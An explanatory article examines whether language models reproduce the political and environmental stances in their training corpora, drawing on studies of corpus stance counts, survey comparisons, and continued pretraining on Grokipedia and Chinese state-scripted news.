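# Do language models reproduce the views in their training data? The case of sustainability in business

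## What does it mean for a model to reproduce the views in its training data?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large collections of text that people wrote. When a model gives an opinion, researchers often attribute the opinion to that text. In *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility*, Ontrup, Bush and colleagues (2025) asked five models how far they agreed that companies should work with their suppliers to reduce environmental harm. The models' average ratings ranged from 5.68 to 6.98 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers suggested that these high ratings might reflect the growing discussion of sustainability in business writing.

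That suggestion is hard to test because "the model learned it from business writing" could describe several different processes. A model might give each view about as often as the training text does. It might give the most common view every time. Or it might write whatever usually appears in the kind of document that the question resembles. The same text can lead to different answers depending on which of these happens, so it helps to know how a model gets from text to an answer.

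### From text to an assistant

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the opening of a document, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run huge numbers of documents through the model and adjust its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next in each document. The documents can be books, news articles, code or forum conversations (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). The whole collection is called the corpus. Typical examples are Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and The Pile, a mixed collection of mostly English text (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*).

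At this point developers have a base model, which does little except continue text. Given a question, it may answer it or write more questions, as if the first were part of a list.

Post-training covers all the later stages, which turn the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) describes the aim as raising the probability of a good response given an instruction, so the model is still learning to predict the next word, but on text someone chose for this purpose. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same question, with one marked as better. Some methods first train a separate "reward model" to score answers, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Others adjust the language model directly from the pairs. The best-known methods of both kinds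 also keep the model fairly close to its starting point.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists the model's training stages in order: pretraining, a shorter "midtraining" stage, an extension to longer documents, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) report in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that pretraining took 90% of the computation used for Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining combined, and that the data for the last stage of its chat version is mainly mathematics and code.

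All of this is training data. But attributing a model's opinion to business literature is a claim about the pretraining corpus, and the model could instead have acquired that opinion from a few thousand example conversations. Developers can also resume pretraining later by training an existing model on additional documents. Researchers use this method, called continued pretraining, to test how a particular body of text affects a model.

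Users also have some influence, since they can use a role prompt to ask the model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a finance director. Marks and colleagues suggest that this works because a model has to learn how many different people write and argue in order to predict their text. In their account, post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which answers by default. They are unsure how complete this account is.

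### Eighty documents in a hundred

In an invented corpus, 100 documents take a side on whether the law should make large companies audit their suppliers' emissions, with 80 in favour and 20 against. The count excludes documents that mention the subject without taking a side. Ceron and colleagues summarise real corpora by subtracting the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and dividing by the total of the two, which here gives (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6.

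Now suppose a base model has to continue a sentence that states the writer's position, and nothing earlier in the document hints at which side the writer is on. If the model gives support a probability of $p$, its average penalty in training is

$$-0.8\ln p-0.2\ln(1-p).$$

The penalty is smallest at $p=0.8$, where it is 0.50. It rises to 0.69 for an even split and to 0.93 at $p=0.99$, because the model then assigns a probability of only 0.01 to the view in the 20 opposing documents. Pretraining therefore pushes the model to reproduce the views in the sense of **matching the proportions** in the text, so about 800 of a thousand sampled continuations would be in favour.

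Real training only approximates this ideal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained small models on an artificial language with known probabilities. Most of the models were less varied in their output than the language, and some were more varied.

**Exaggerating the majority view** requires no further training. If the software that turns a model's probabilities into words always picks the most likely continuation, the same model gives 100% support. This also loses information about the corpus, because a corpus split 51 to 49 would produce the same answers as one split 99 to 1. Temperature, the usual setting for levels of support in between, raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results, so at $T=0.5$ the 80% becomes 94%.

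Preference optimisation can build a similar effect into the model itself. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the standard result that the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is larger when training holds the model less tightly to its starting point. In the example, support begins with odds of 4 to 1. If $\beta r$ is 3 higher for supportive answers than for opposing ones, the odds become $4e^{3}$, or about 80 to 1, which raises support to nearly 99%. The same advantage for opposing answers would lower support to about 17%. A very lopsided model may therefore have exaggerated the views in its corpus, or it may follow the preferences of whoever marked the answers, and we can't tell which from the lopsidedness alone.

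Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested a real counterpart to the 80-in-100 case in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. But when they asked it to describe the split in a single answer, it correctly gave 70 and 30.

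Base models matched the target splits better than post-trained models did, though not well. Jang and colleagues measured the share of answers that would have to change to hit the target, averaged over five targets. It was about 0.2 for three base models and 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 for their post-trained versions. The researchers stated the splits in the prompt, so the experiment does not directly show what happens to a split that a model absorbed from its training text. But it does show that a post-trained model can give the same answer every time even when there is no underlying unanimity, so near-identical questionnaire ratings are weak evidence of how one-sided the training text was.

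### The kind of document

The calculation above assumed that nothing in the document hinted at the writer's side. Usually something does. Suppose the same 100 documents break down like this:

| Kind of document | In favour | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual reports and company web pages | 29 | 1 | 97% |
| News and opinion articles | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Trade forums and industry submissions | 11 | 9 | 55% |
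| All documents | 80 | 20 | 80% |

A base model that has learned these patterns should express support about 97% of the time when a prompt has the layout and tone of an annual report, but only a little more than half the time when a prompt reads like a trade forum. Both rates accurately reflect the same corpus. Here the model reproduces **the view typical of the kind of document or speaker that the prompt suggests**. This is still proportion-matching, but it is done separately for each context, so the overall 80% may not appear in answers to any particular prompt.

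*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) gives some evidence that models sort text by source in this way. During pretraining, the researchers put each document's web address at the top of its text. Adding wikipedia.org before a prompt then made toxic output several times less likely, and adding an invented address, factquizmaster.com, raised scores on common-sense questions by six percentage points. After also testing meaningless codes in place of the addresses, the researchers concluded that addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. The effect could be weaker in ordinary models, which have no explicit labels and must infer the source from wording and layout.

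Questionnaires and chats with a helpful assistant are also kinds of documents, and neither looks much like an annual report. If a post-trained model rates supplier cooperation highly in a survey format, its rating might depend on how people fill in surveys or how the Assistant character usually talks, and have little to do with company reports. Dierking and colleagues also distinguish a model's default answer from its ability to take up another view on request. A model can strongly favor one side by default and still argue the other side well when asked, so the default alone is a poor guide to the range of views it has learned.

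### Stances, values and beliefs

A stance is consistent support for, or opposition to, a stated claim or policy. Consistency matters because a single answer can depend on how the question is worded. Ceron and colleagues gave a model 72 versions of each of their 239 policy statements, including paraphrases and a negated form, and collected 30 answers to each version, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A model that agrees with both a statement and its negation tends to agree regardless of content, so it has no stance on that statement.

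A value is a general priority that shows up across many stances. Support for emissions audits is one stance. If a model also backs higher fuel taxes and recommends a low-carbon supplier over a cheaper competitor, the pattern begins to look like a priority for the environment over cost. Bhatia and colleagues use "value" more narrowly, to mean the average mix of supporting, neutral and opposing answers on one topic, such as immigration.

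Both differ from a factual belief. Bhatia and colleagues contrast asking whether to stop immigration, which calls for a judgement, with asking what the current immigration rate is. Similarly, whether audits reduce emissions is a factual question, but whether the law should require them calls for a judgement. Questionnaires on business ethics tend to mix the two. Ontrup and colleagues used the item "Social responsibility and profitability can be compatible", which a manager who cares only about profit could agree with on the evidence. A model may also agree with its training text on a factual belief because the text is right, so researchers can learn little from such agreement about whether the model has absorbed anyone's priorities.

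### Web text and public opinion

A training corpus gives more weight to people who write more and leaves out people who write nothing. Stoltz and colleagues trace the supply of text to the people who wrote blog posts and social media comments, uploaded digitised books or updated Wikipedia. Organisations with communications departments also write a great deal. The model learns from every token, so a 50,000-word annual report supplies about a thousand times as many predictions as a 50-word customer review. A polling organisation chooses whom to ask and gives more weight to the answers of groups that respond too rarely, but nobody does this for the web. Developers do filter the text, but usually for quality and language rather than balance of opinion.

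Most pretraining documents take no political side. In four pretraining corpora, Ceron and colleagues classed an average of 5.4% of sampled documents as leaning left or right. Documents that argue about any one policy must be an even smaller share, and they come from people who cared enough to write. A model could therefore match its corpus perfectly and still produce views that most voters don't hold, so a gap between a model and the public is not evidence that the model has departed from its training data.

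Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) measured that gap in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, the first of two influential studies from that year. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls to nine models and compared the answers with those of the public and of 60 demographic groups. Their score depends on how far apart the answers are. If everyone in a poll chose the top answer of four, a model that always chose the second would score 0.67, and one that always chose the last would score 0. All 60 groups resembled the US public more closely than any of the models did. The most heavily post-trained model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, whereas no real group of people is that uniform on a contested question. The base models resembled one another. Santurkar and colleagues thought this might be because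 all had learned from snapshots of the internet, and so from similar pools of writers, but they did not examine the training text to check.

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested how changing the training text affects a model's political views. They continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, separately on six collections of roughly equal size. Each collection contained left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news outlets or the discussion site Reddit. The researchers then scored the models on a 62-statement political test with scales from −10 to 10. The models generally moved in the direction of the added text, but most shifts were small. The most striking exception was RoBERTa after training on left-leaning Reddit posts, when its score on the social scale went from 2.97 to −3.03, with lower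 scores being more liberal.

Later work has gone further than either study. Ceron and colleagues counted the stances in several corpora and compared them with the answers of models trained on those corpora. Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' stances at intervals during post-training.

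## Do models' stances match those counted in their training text?

Ceron and colleagues compared models' stances with those in their training text on eight kinds of policy and found an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 means the scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they are unrelated.

One of the eight policies is environmental protection, so the study is more relevant than most to why models favour sustainability in business. But the correlation supports a narrower conclusion than its size suggests.

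Few developers publish their training data, which limits any study of this kind. From those that do, Ceron and colleagues chose three families of models whose data overlapped as little as possible. Falcon2-11B was trained on RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages, and Pythia-12B on The Pile. Olmo is the most useful of the three because its developers publish the data for post-training as well as pretraining. The paper first appeared in September 2025. An earlier version examined Olmo 2, and a 2026 revision used Olmo 3 and newer classifiers but reports that Olmo 2 shows very similar patterns. The revision labels its document counts for each policy with the names of the Olmo 2 datasets, such as Dolma2.

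### From documents to a score

A corpus like Dolma2, which takes up 22.4 terabytes, is too large to classify in full, so the researchers drew random samples of about 300,000 documents from Dolma2 and 200,000 from each of the other pretraining corpora. To check that these samples were large enough, they compared two samples from Dolma2, one twice the size of the other. Left-leaning documents made up 4.1% of the smaller sample and 4.3% of the larger.

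Language models then did the classifying, in two steps. The first step sorted documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral, where "neutral" covers both documents with no political content and documents with no evident side. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of between 1.66 and 6.28. The second step took the documents with a political lean and recorded whether each one supported, opposed or took no position on the eight policies:

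- expanded environmental protection
- an expanded welfare state
- a liberal society (civil rights, gender equality and minority protections)
- an open foreign policy
- liberal economic policy (free markets, deregulation and privatisation)
- restrictive financial policy (spending cuts and debt reduction)
- restrictive migration policy
- law and order

The stance score for a dataset uses the same formula as the invented corpus of 100 documents. In Dolma2, 1,513 documents supported environmental protection and 376 opposed it, so

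$$\frac{1513-376}{1513+376}=\frac{1137}{1889}\approx 0.60.$$

By coincidence this is the same 80-to-20 split as in the invented corpus. The supervised fine-tuning set has 304 supporting documents and only 9 opposing ones, which gives 295/313, or 0.94. Here are the counts for the environment and for free-market policy, the two issues closest to business, with the scores that follow from them:

| Dataset | Use | Environment: for / against | Score | Free markets: for / against | Score |
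|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma2 | Pretraining, Olmo 2 | 1,513 / 376 | 0.60 | 681 / 2,134 | −0.52 |
| Dolmino2 | Midtraining, Olmo 2 | 2,664 / 558 | 0.65 | 1,082 / 2,567 | −0.41 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon2 | 839 / 217 | 0.59 | 397 / 1,153 | −0.49 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 1,061 / 313 | 0.54 | 611 / 1,680 | −0.47 |
| Tulu SFT 2 | Supervised fine-tuning, Olmo 2 | 304 / 9 | 0.94 | 44 / 108 | −0.42 |
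| DPO mix 2 | Preference optimisation, Olmo 2 | 1,312 / 73 | 0.89 | 195 / 668 | −0.55 |

All four collections of pretraining and midtraining text lean towards environmental protection by roughly four to one. The two post-training sets lean the same way much more strongly, at about 34 to 1 and 18 to 1, but they are far smaller, and the fine-tuning score is based on only 313 of about 193,000 documents. Ceron and colleagues found that, in the Olmo 3 data, the fine-tuning set had a significantly stronger environmental stance than the pretraining corpora, but the preference data did not.

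There is no such jump for free-market policy. Text in the fine-tuning set is slightly less opposed to it than text in Dolma2, so the post-training data does not exaggerate every stance in the pretraining text.

### Scoring the models

The 239 policy statements come from voting advice applications in seven European countries. These applications help voters find the party closest to their views. Experts had already linked each statement to one or more of the eight policies. For example, agreeing that childcare should be free for at least three days a week counts as support for an expanded welfare state.

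The 72 wordings of each statement are the product of six versions (the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a reversal of meaning) and 12 instructions. A model's score on one statement comes from the same formula, with agreements and disagreements in place of documents. A score near 0 means that its answer keeps changing with the wording. The researchers then combined the statement scores $r_j$ for each policy as

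$$\text{stance}=\frac{\sum_j |r_j|\,(a_j r_j)}{\sum_j |r_j|},$$

where $a_j$ is 1 if agreeing with the statement favours the policy and −1 if agreeing opposes it.

The weights $|r_j|$ give firm answers more influence than wavering ones. Suppose a policy has two statements, agreement with either would favour it, and a model scores 0.9 on one and −0.1 on the other. The ordinary average is 0.4, but the formula gives (0.81 − 0.01)/1.0 = 0.8. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it makes a model look more decided than an ordinary average would. The document scores have no equivalent weighting, so a model score of 0.8 and a corpus score of 0.6 would not show that the model has exaggerated the text.

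The base models had weak scores, mostly because they answered inconsistently, but they nearly always leaned the same way. Pythia differed from the others on migration, slightly favouring restrictions. After post-training, the Olmo models supported environmental protection, welfare, a liberal society and an open foreign policy. They opposed free-market policy, restrictive financial policy and restrictive migration policy, and had no clear stance on law and order.

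### What a correlation of 0.88 can show

Each correlation compares eight scores for a model with eight scores for a dataset. In the earlier version, the correlation was 0.88 for the Olmo 2 base model and its main pretraining corpus, 0.93 for the fine-tuned model and the fine-tuning set, 0.82 for Falcon2 and RefinedWeb, and 0.63 for Pythia and The Pile. Pythia's correlation was not statistically significant in that version or in the revision.

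The correlation of 0.88 is calculated from only eight points, because the researchers grouped the 239 individual statements into eight policies before comparing them with the text. With eight points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the standard 95% interval around 0.88 runs from 0.46 to 0.98.

The eight policies also aren't independent tests. Ceron and colleagues list which side of each policy counts as left, and the corpora lean left on every one. A model that took the left side on all eight with equal strength would score 1 on four policies and −1 on the other four. Its scores would correlate at 0.93 with those of Dolma2, which is higher than the average for the real models, even though it had learned nothing about how opinion differs between issues. The result is therefore good evidence that models and their corpora lean in the same political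 direction, but much weaker evidence that a model has picked up the balance of opinion on each issue separately.

The correlation also doesn't depend on how strong the stances are. It would be 1 if every score of a model were half that of its corpus, or if every score were a third higher. It is therefore hard to tell from the correlation whether a model matches the proportions in the text or exaggerates the majority view.

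There is a further difficulty in linking a model to its own corpus. The researchers chose datasets with little overlap, but the stance scores of the different corpora turned out to correlate at 0.96 on average. RefinedWeb and The Pile reached 0.997. This leaves little room for a model to match its own corpus and not the others. If a model correlates at 0.88 with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with a second one, then the model's correlation with the second can't be lower than

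$$0.96\times0.88-\sqrt{(1-0.96^2)(1-0.88^2)}\approx 0.71,$$

and it could be as high as 0.98. The post-training data raises the same problem. The eight scores for the Olmo 2 fine-tuning set correlate at 0.93 with those for Dolma2, so a fine-tuned model that matches one of them will tend to match the other. A high correlation can't show which stage of training a stance came from.

A more telling comparison would hold the policy constant and vary the corpus, to see whether models trained on greener text give greener answers. But the existing corpora are too similar for this test, with environmental scores for pretraining and midtraining text running only from 0.54 to 0.65. The models also differ in size, age and design. Researchers can instead change the training text themselves.

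Ceron and colleagues say their correlation does not establish causality, though they consider it strong evidence that the make-up of the training data is a key influence. Part of their case doesn't depend on the size of the correlation. The base models already leaned the same way as the post-trained ones, and a base model's lean must come somehow from its pretraining and midtraining text, so post-training is unlikely to have created the lean. Post-training may have strengthened it, or may only have made the models answer questions more consistently, and the researchers say they can't fully separate these two effects.

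It is still unclear how the lean gets from text to model. A model's support for environmental protection may reflect the number of supportive documents, as the comparison assumes. It could also reflect a general association among left-leaning positions, or the kind of text that usually follows a survey question.

### How far to trust the counts

Any error in the classification affects all of these figures. To check the left-right step, Ceron and colleagues used 4,434 news articles that two experts had labelled by hand, with a third person settling disagreements. The classifier in the earlier version got 75% of them right. It rarely confused left with right. Neutral articles were more of a problem, because it labelled 14.1% of them left-leaning and 5.5% right-leaning.

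These mistakes matter a lot because most documents in a corpus are neutral. Even in a corpus with no political documents, a classifier that errs in this pattern would label 2.6 documents left-leaning for every one it labelled right-leaning. The earlier version reported ratios between 2.3 and 3.1 for the pretraining and midtraining text. Its classifier marked only 4% to 7% of the sampled documents as political, so ordinary web pages are probably easier to recognise as neutral than news articles. But some of the imbalance could still come from the classifier. The revision instead combined two newer models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma4, and counted a document as political if either model labelled it political.

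The researchers also checked for lean without a classifier, by looking at which news outlets the documents came from. In the revision, left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the documents from outlets with a known lean. But about three-quarters of the outlets on the researchers' list lean left. When the earlier version corrected for this, the left-leaning share fell to between 59% and 65%. The corpora do seem to lean left, but by less than two to one on this corrected measure.

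Two people labelled the policy stances in 200 documents from Dolma. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models tested on these labels in the revision, did well on the environment, with a precision of 0.85 (the share of its labels that were correct) and a recall of 0.92 (the share of true cases it found). It did less well on free-market policy, at 0.73 and 0.80. Only 8 of the 200 documents opposed environmental protection, so the sample is a weak test of how well a classifier recognises opposition. If one in ten of Dolma2's 1,513 "supporting" documents actually opposed environmental protection, Dolma2's score would fall from 0.60 to 0.44.

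The change of classifiers between versions happens to show how much the results depend on them. The earlier version put 12% of Dolma's political documents in favour of environmental protection and 1% against, for a score of about 0.85. With the newer classifiers the score is 0.60. The estimated number of supporting documents for each opposing one fell from about twelve to four, for what appears to be the same corpus. The average correlation with the models barely changed, from 0.87 to 0.88. The direction of the lean is robust, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

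The evidence on free-market policy is even less reliable. In the first round of hand labelling, the two annotators agreed less about it than about any other policy. Their kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.39, compared with 0.72 for the environment. Of the 200 hand-labelled documents, which the researchers chose because their topics were close to the policy statements, 40 supported free-market policy and 28 opposed it, whereas the automatic count for Dolma2 found three opponents for every supporter. However, the researchers selected the two samples differently, and 68 documents is a small number. On the environment, the hand labels and the automatic counts both showed more supporters than opponents, with 21 supporters and 8 opponents in the hand labels.

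Replacing one language model with another can't remove errors that language models share. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) repeated an earlier experiment on human coders, using language models to judge whether political statements were positive, negative or neutral. The models' judgements shifted with the party named as the source. Human coders had shown this bias only for parties at the extremes, but the models also showed it for centre-left and centre-right parties. A classifier with the same bias might label an ambiguous article as supporting climate policy because it names a left-wing party. If the models under study make the same association when they answer policy questions, their answers will appear to match the text better than they do.

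### Supreme Court cases

A second study, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025), avoids some of these problems by asking more questions and considering a rival explanation. It used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. Political scientists had already surveyed between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans about each case. In one, the Court ruled that states could not ban religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The survey found that 54% of the public agreed, including 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

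Xu and colleagues put the same questions to eight post-trained models and collected 30 answers per case from each. They then searched five corpora for documents containing keywords from each case, and had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision, from 1 to 5. Its ratings correlated at 0.68 with those of a human annotator. For every case, they then had a level of support in the corpora, in each model's answers and among the public.

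The cleanest test involves two versions of the first Olmo model, the only models in the study that were certainly trained on the exact corpus the researchers searched, Dolma. Their answers correlated with the text of that corpus at 0.57 and 0.63. These correlations are lower than those of Ceron and colleagues but in some ways more convincing, because they rest on 32 questions and are very unlikely to be due to chance. Still, a straight-line relationship with the corpus accounts for only 32% to 40% of the variation between cases (the square of each correlation).

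The models generally did not match the surveyed public. Xu and colleagues tested whether each model's answers correlated more strongly with training text than with the views of human groups. They used a significance test that, unlike ordinary ones, accounts for both correlations involving the same model's answers. Both Olmo models were significantly closer to Dolma than to the human groups. The test was inconclusive for Llama 3 70B, whose answers had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama, an approximation of its training corpus, and 0.48 with Democratic voters.

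GPT-4o also matched Dolma and two other open corpora significantly better than it matched people, although OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. That data may well resemble the open corpora, but the result also confirms that a close match with a corpus does not identify the source of a model's stances. Two models did not fit the pattern. T0 correlated significantly only with the general public, and BLOOMZ, which was trained on many languages, did not match the English corpora. Xu and colleagues suggest that BLOOMZ's non-English training text contained a different mix of political views.

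They found no significant relationship with the post-training data, which seems to contradict the 0.93 that Ceron and colleagues reported. The most likely reason is that there were too few relevant documents. Only 15 of the 32 cases had any relevant text in the fine-tuning set, and only 10 had any in the preference data. A search for documents about a particular court case will miss most of the text that Ceron and colleagues counted under broad headings such as "liberal society".

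The same breadth caused a problem for Ceron and colleagues on foreign policy. In the earlier version of their paper, the base models supported an open foreign policy while the pretraining text leaned slightly against it. The researchers read the material and found that the policy statements were mostly about the European Union, while the documents were mostly about wars, US trade and China. "Environmental protection" is a similarly broad label. The classifier's instructions describe it as climate action, green energy and the regulation of emissions, and a document in favour of a carbon tax may not address whether companies should help their suppliers pollute less.

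### Which documents support the environment?

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 political topics in C4, a web corpus used in training Google's T5 and PaLM models. It found a strong progressive lean on social topics such as gender equality and abortion, but a fairly even balance on economic ones. The balance on economic topics fits the hand labels for free-market policy better than the automatic counts, which is another reason to be careful about calling web text hostile to business. The paper also found evidence that bias in the corpus can carry over into models' answers.

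None of these studies counted company documents separately. Ceron and colleagues came closest by listing the websites that supplied most political documents. Blogs were the largest source. Left-leaning documents came more often from established news organisations, above all The Guardian and HuffPost, with small contributions from environmental sites such as Tree Hugger. The documents on climate and sustainability read more like political argument than annual reports. Left-leaning ones stressed urgency and scientific authority, while right-leaning ones emphasised economic stability and doubted the case for rapid regulation.

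A list of the biggest websites would miss most company writing, because each company publishes on its own site. The left-right filter could exclude even more of it. An annual report that sets out a plan to cut emissions, without arguing for any law or party, would probably count as neutral and never reach the second step. When the researchers grouped 30,000 neutral documents by topic, "Project Management Work" and "Capital Markets" were among the 20 largest groups, with 883 and 431 documents. The four-to-one majority for environmental protection therefore describes political writing. It suggests a model could have picked up a favourable view of environmental policy from news and blogs alone, but it doesn't measure what business writing contributed.

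## Does changing the training text change a model's stances?

Ceron and colleagues could not tell which corpus a model's stances came from because the corpora they compared were too similar. In an experiment, researchers can train two copies of one model on texts chosen to differ and keep everything else the same. If the copies then disagree about environmental policy by more than chance would explain, the difference in text caused the disagreement.

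Suppose researchers train a model further on 10,000 sustainability reports, and it then rates environmental cooperation higher than before. It may have picked up the views in the reports. But their upbeat corporate prose might also have made it more positive about everything, and any extra training can disturb what a model learned earlier. A comparison with the original model can't separate these effects. A better comparison is a copy of the original model trained on 10,000 annual reports that leave out sustainability but are the same length and from the same years.

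Researchers can change the training text at different stages. Training a new model from scratch comes closest to how a corpus normally affects a model, but it costs the most. Continued pretraining of an existing model, which Feng and colleagues used on RoBERTa and GPT-2, is much cheaper. Fine-tuning a finished assistant on a few thousand questions and answers is cheaper still but reveals the least about pretraining.

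### The same subjects in two encyclopedias

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much the choice of comparison matters. Its experiment used two encyclopedias that cover many of the same subjects, Wikipedia and Grokipedia. The language model Grok wrote all of Grokipedia, which appeared in late 2025. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), four language models judged 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government. According to these models, Grokipedia favours economically right-wing politicians and is harsher on socially liberal ones, whom Wikipedia treats favourably.

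Elbouanani and colleagues found 52,304 political articles that exist in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia. They trained copies of two Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on either the Wikipedia or the Grokipedia versions, with identical settings. Each model then debated 62 political statements with simulated users who argued from either left-wing or right-wing values. Both kinds of user defended both sides of every statement, so the researchers could compare how often a model accepted left-wing and right-wing reasoning for the same position. The table gives the gap in acceptance rates in favour of left-wing users, in percentage points.

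| Model | Original | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.2 | 13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.3 | 8.6 | 0.1 |

After training on Grokipedia, neither model had a gap that differed significantly from zero. This training reduced the larger model's gap by 14.2 points from the original. Training on Wikipedia articles on the same subjects reduced it by 5.7 points, so only 8.5 points come from the difference between the encyclopedias.

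One of the 62 statements is that a company's only social responsibility should be to deliver profits to its shareholders. This is a strong form of shareholder primacy, the view that a company should serve its owners' financial interests first. The gaps in the table combine all 62 statements, so they don't show the result for this one. They also measure how readily a model accepts an argument, which is related to its stance but not the same.

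### Scripted news from China

The most extensive study of this kind is *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026. Waight, Yang and colleagues asked whether governments that control the media also affect language models through the text the models learn from.

They first checked whether such text appears in a training corpus. They used two sets of articles, which they call "state-coordinated": 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article that human readers would usually suspect copying. About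 3.1 million of the 189 million documents (1.64%) matched.

There were about 41 times as many matching documents as documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. The share was much higher on the subjects the government controls most closely. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

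This concentration on a subject matters because a model learns to predict text in context. When a document is about a Communist Party congress, the best prediction of the next word depends mostly on other documents about Party congresses, and the millions of pages about football are almost irrelevant. If 500 documents in a corpus of a million discuss whether companies should help their suppliers cut emissions, and companies wrote 400 of them, those 400 are only 0.04% of the corpus but 80% of the documents on that question.

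12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Most were on other websites that reused the wording, so counting by publisher would have missed them.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested their models indirectly. They selected 1,000 20-word phrases distinctive of state-coordinated articles, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase, and checked whether it produced something very close to the rest. Five commercial models did this for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. The state-coordinated phrases also had more possible endings than the comparison phrases, which made them harder to complete by guessing. The models had therefore probably trained on the articles or on copies of them, but this test does not show whether that affected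 their answers.

### Training Llama on the news

To answer it, the researchers needed a model whose training they could alter. They chose Llama 2 13B, an older model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on three sets of Chinese documents, with a fresh copy of the model for each:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
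- ordinary web pages of similar length from CulturaX, excluding any that resembled state-coordinated text

The researchers trained each copy on up to 64,000 examples and saved a version after every 6,400. They then gave every version the same brief fine-tuning, mostly in English, so it could answer questions. A copy of Llama 2 with only this fine-tuning was the baseline. They asked all the versions 144 questions in Chinese about China and used GPT-4o to judge which answer in each pair reflected better on the country.

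The model retrained on 6,400 scripted examples (at most 3.3 million tokens) gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of the comparisons, where 50% would have meant no difference.

The unscripted news and the ordinary web pages also raised the figure above 50%, so part of the effect comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. But scripted news had the largest effect. The comparison with unscripted news is the most useful, because both sets came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar subjects. However, the topics were matched only roughly, using categories as broad as "business and finance", so the two sets may have differed in subject as well as slant.

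The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, and a small change to most answers could produce it. But some of the changes were large. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the baseline model and the copy trained on 64,000 examples of ordinary web text both answered that it is. The copy trained on unscripted news answered that it is not and described the political system as a hybrid, while the copy trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

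Answers about other countries changed much less. The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in English, with Japanese and Korean in between because they share some tokens with Chinese. The researchers got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The effect of the news articles became smaller when they translated the fine-tuning examples into Chinese.

The timing of the training probably made the effect larger than usual. Text used late in training tends to influence a model more than earlier text, and the news articles came at the end of Llama's pretraining. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be scattered among far more text. Waight and colleagues say they do not know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training.

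### Chinese and English, and 37 other countries

They therefore looked for signs of the same effect in commercial models. If Chinese news mainly affects answers in Chinese, a model should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers to hide the original language. Nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair. For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For other questions, the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would produce. When a language model judged the answers about China instead, the figures were 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The pattern also appeared with questions that real users had asked.

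The same model gives both answers, so its size and design can't explain the difference. State control is one possible explanation. Another is that people who write in Chinese are more favourable to China than people who write in English.

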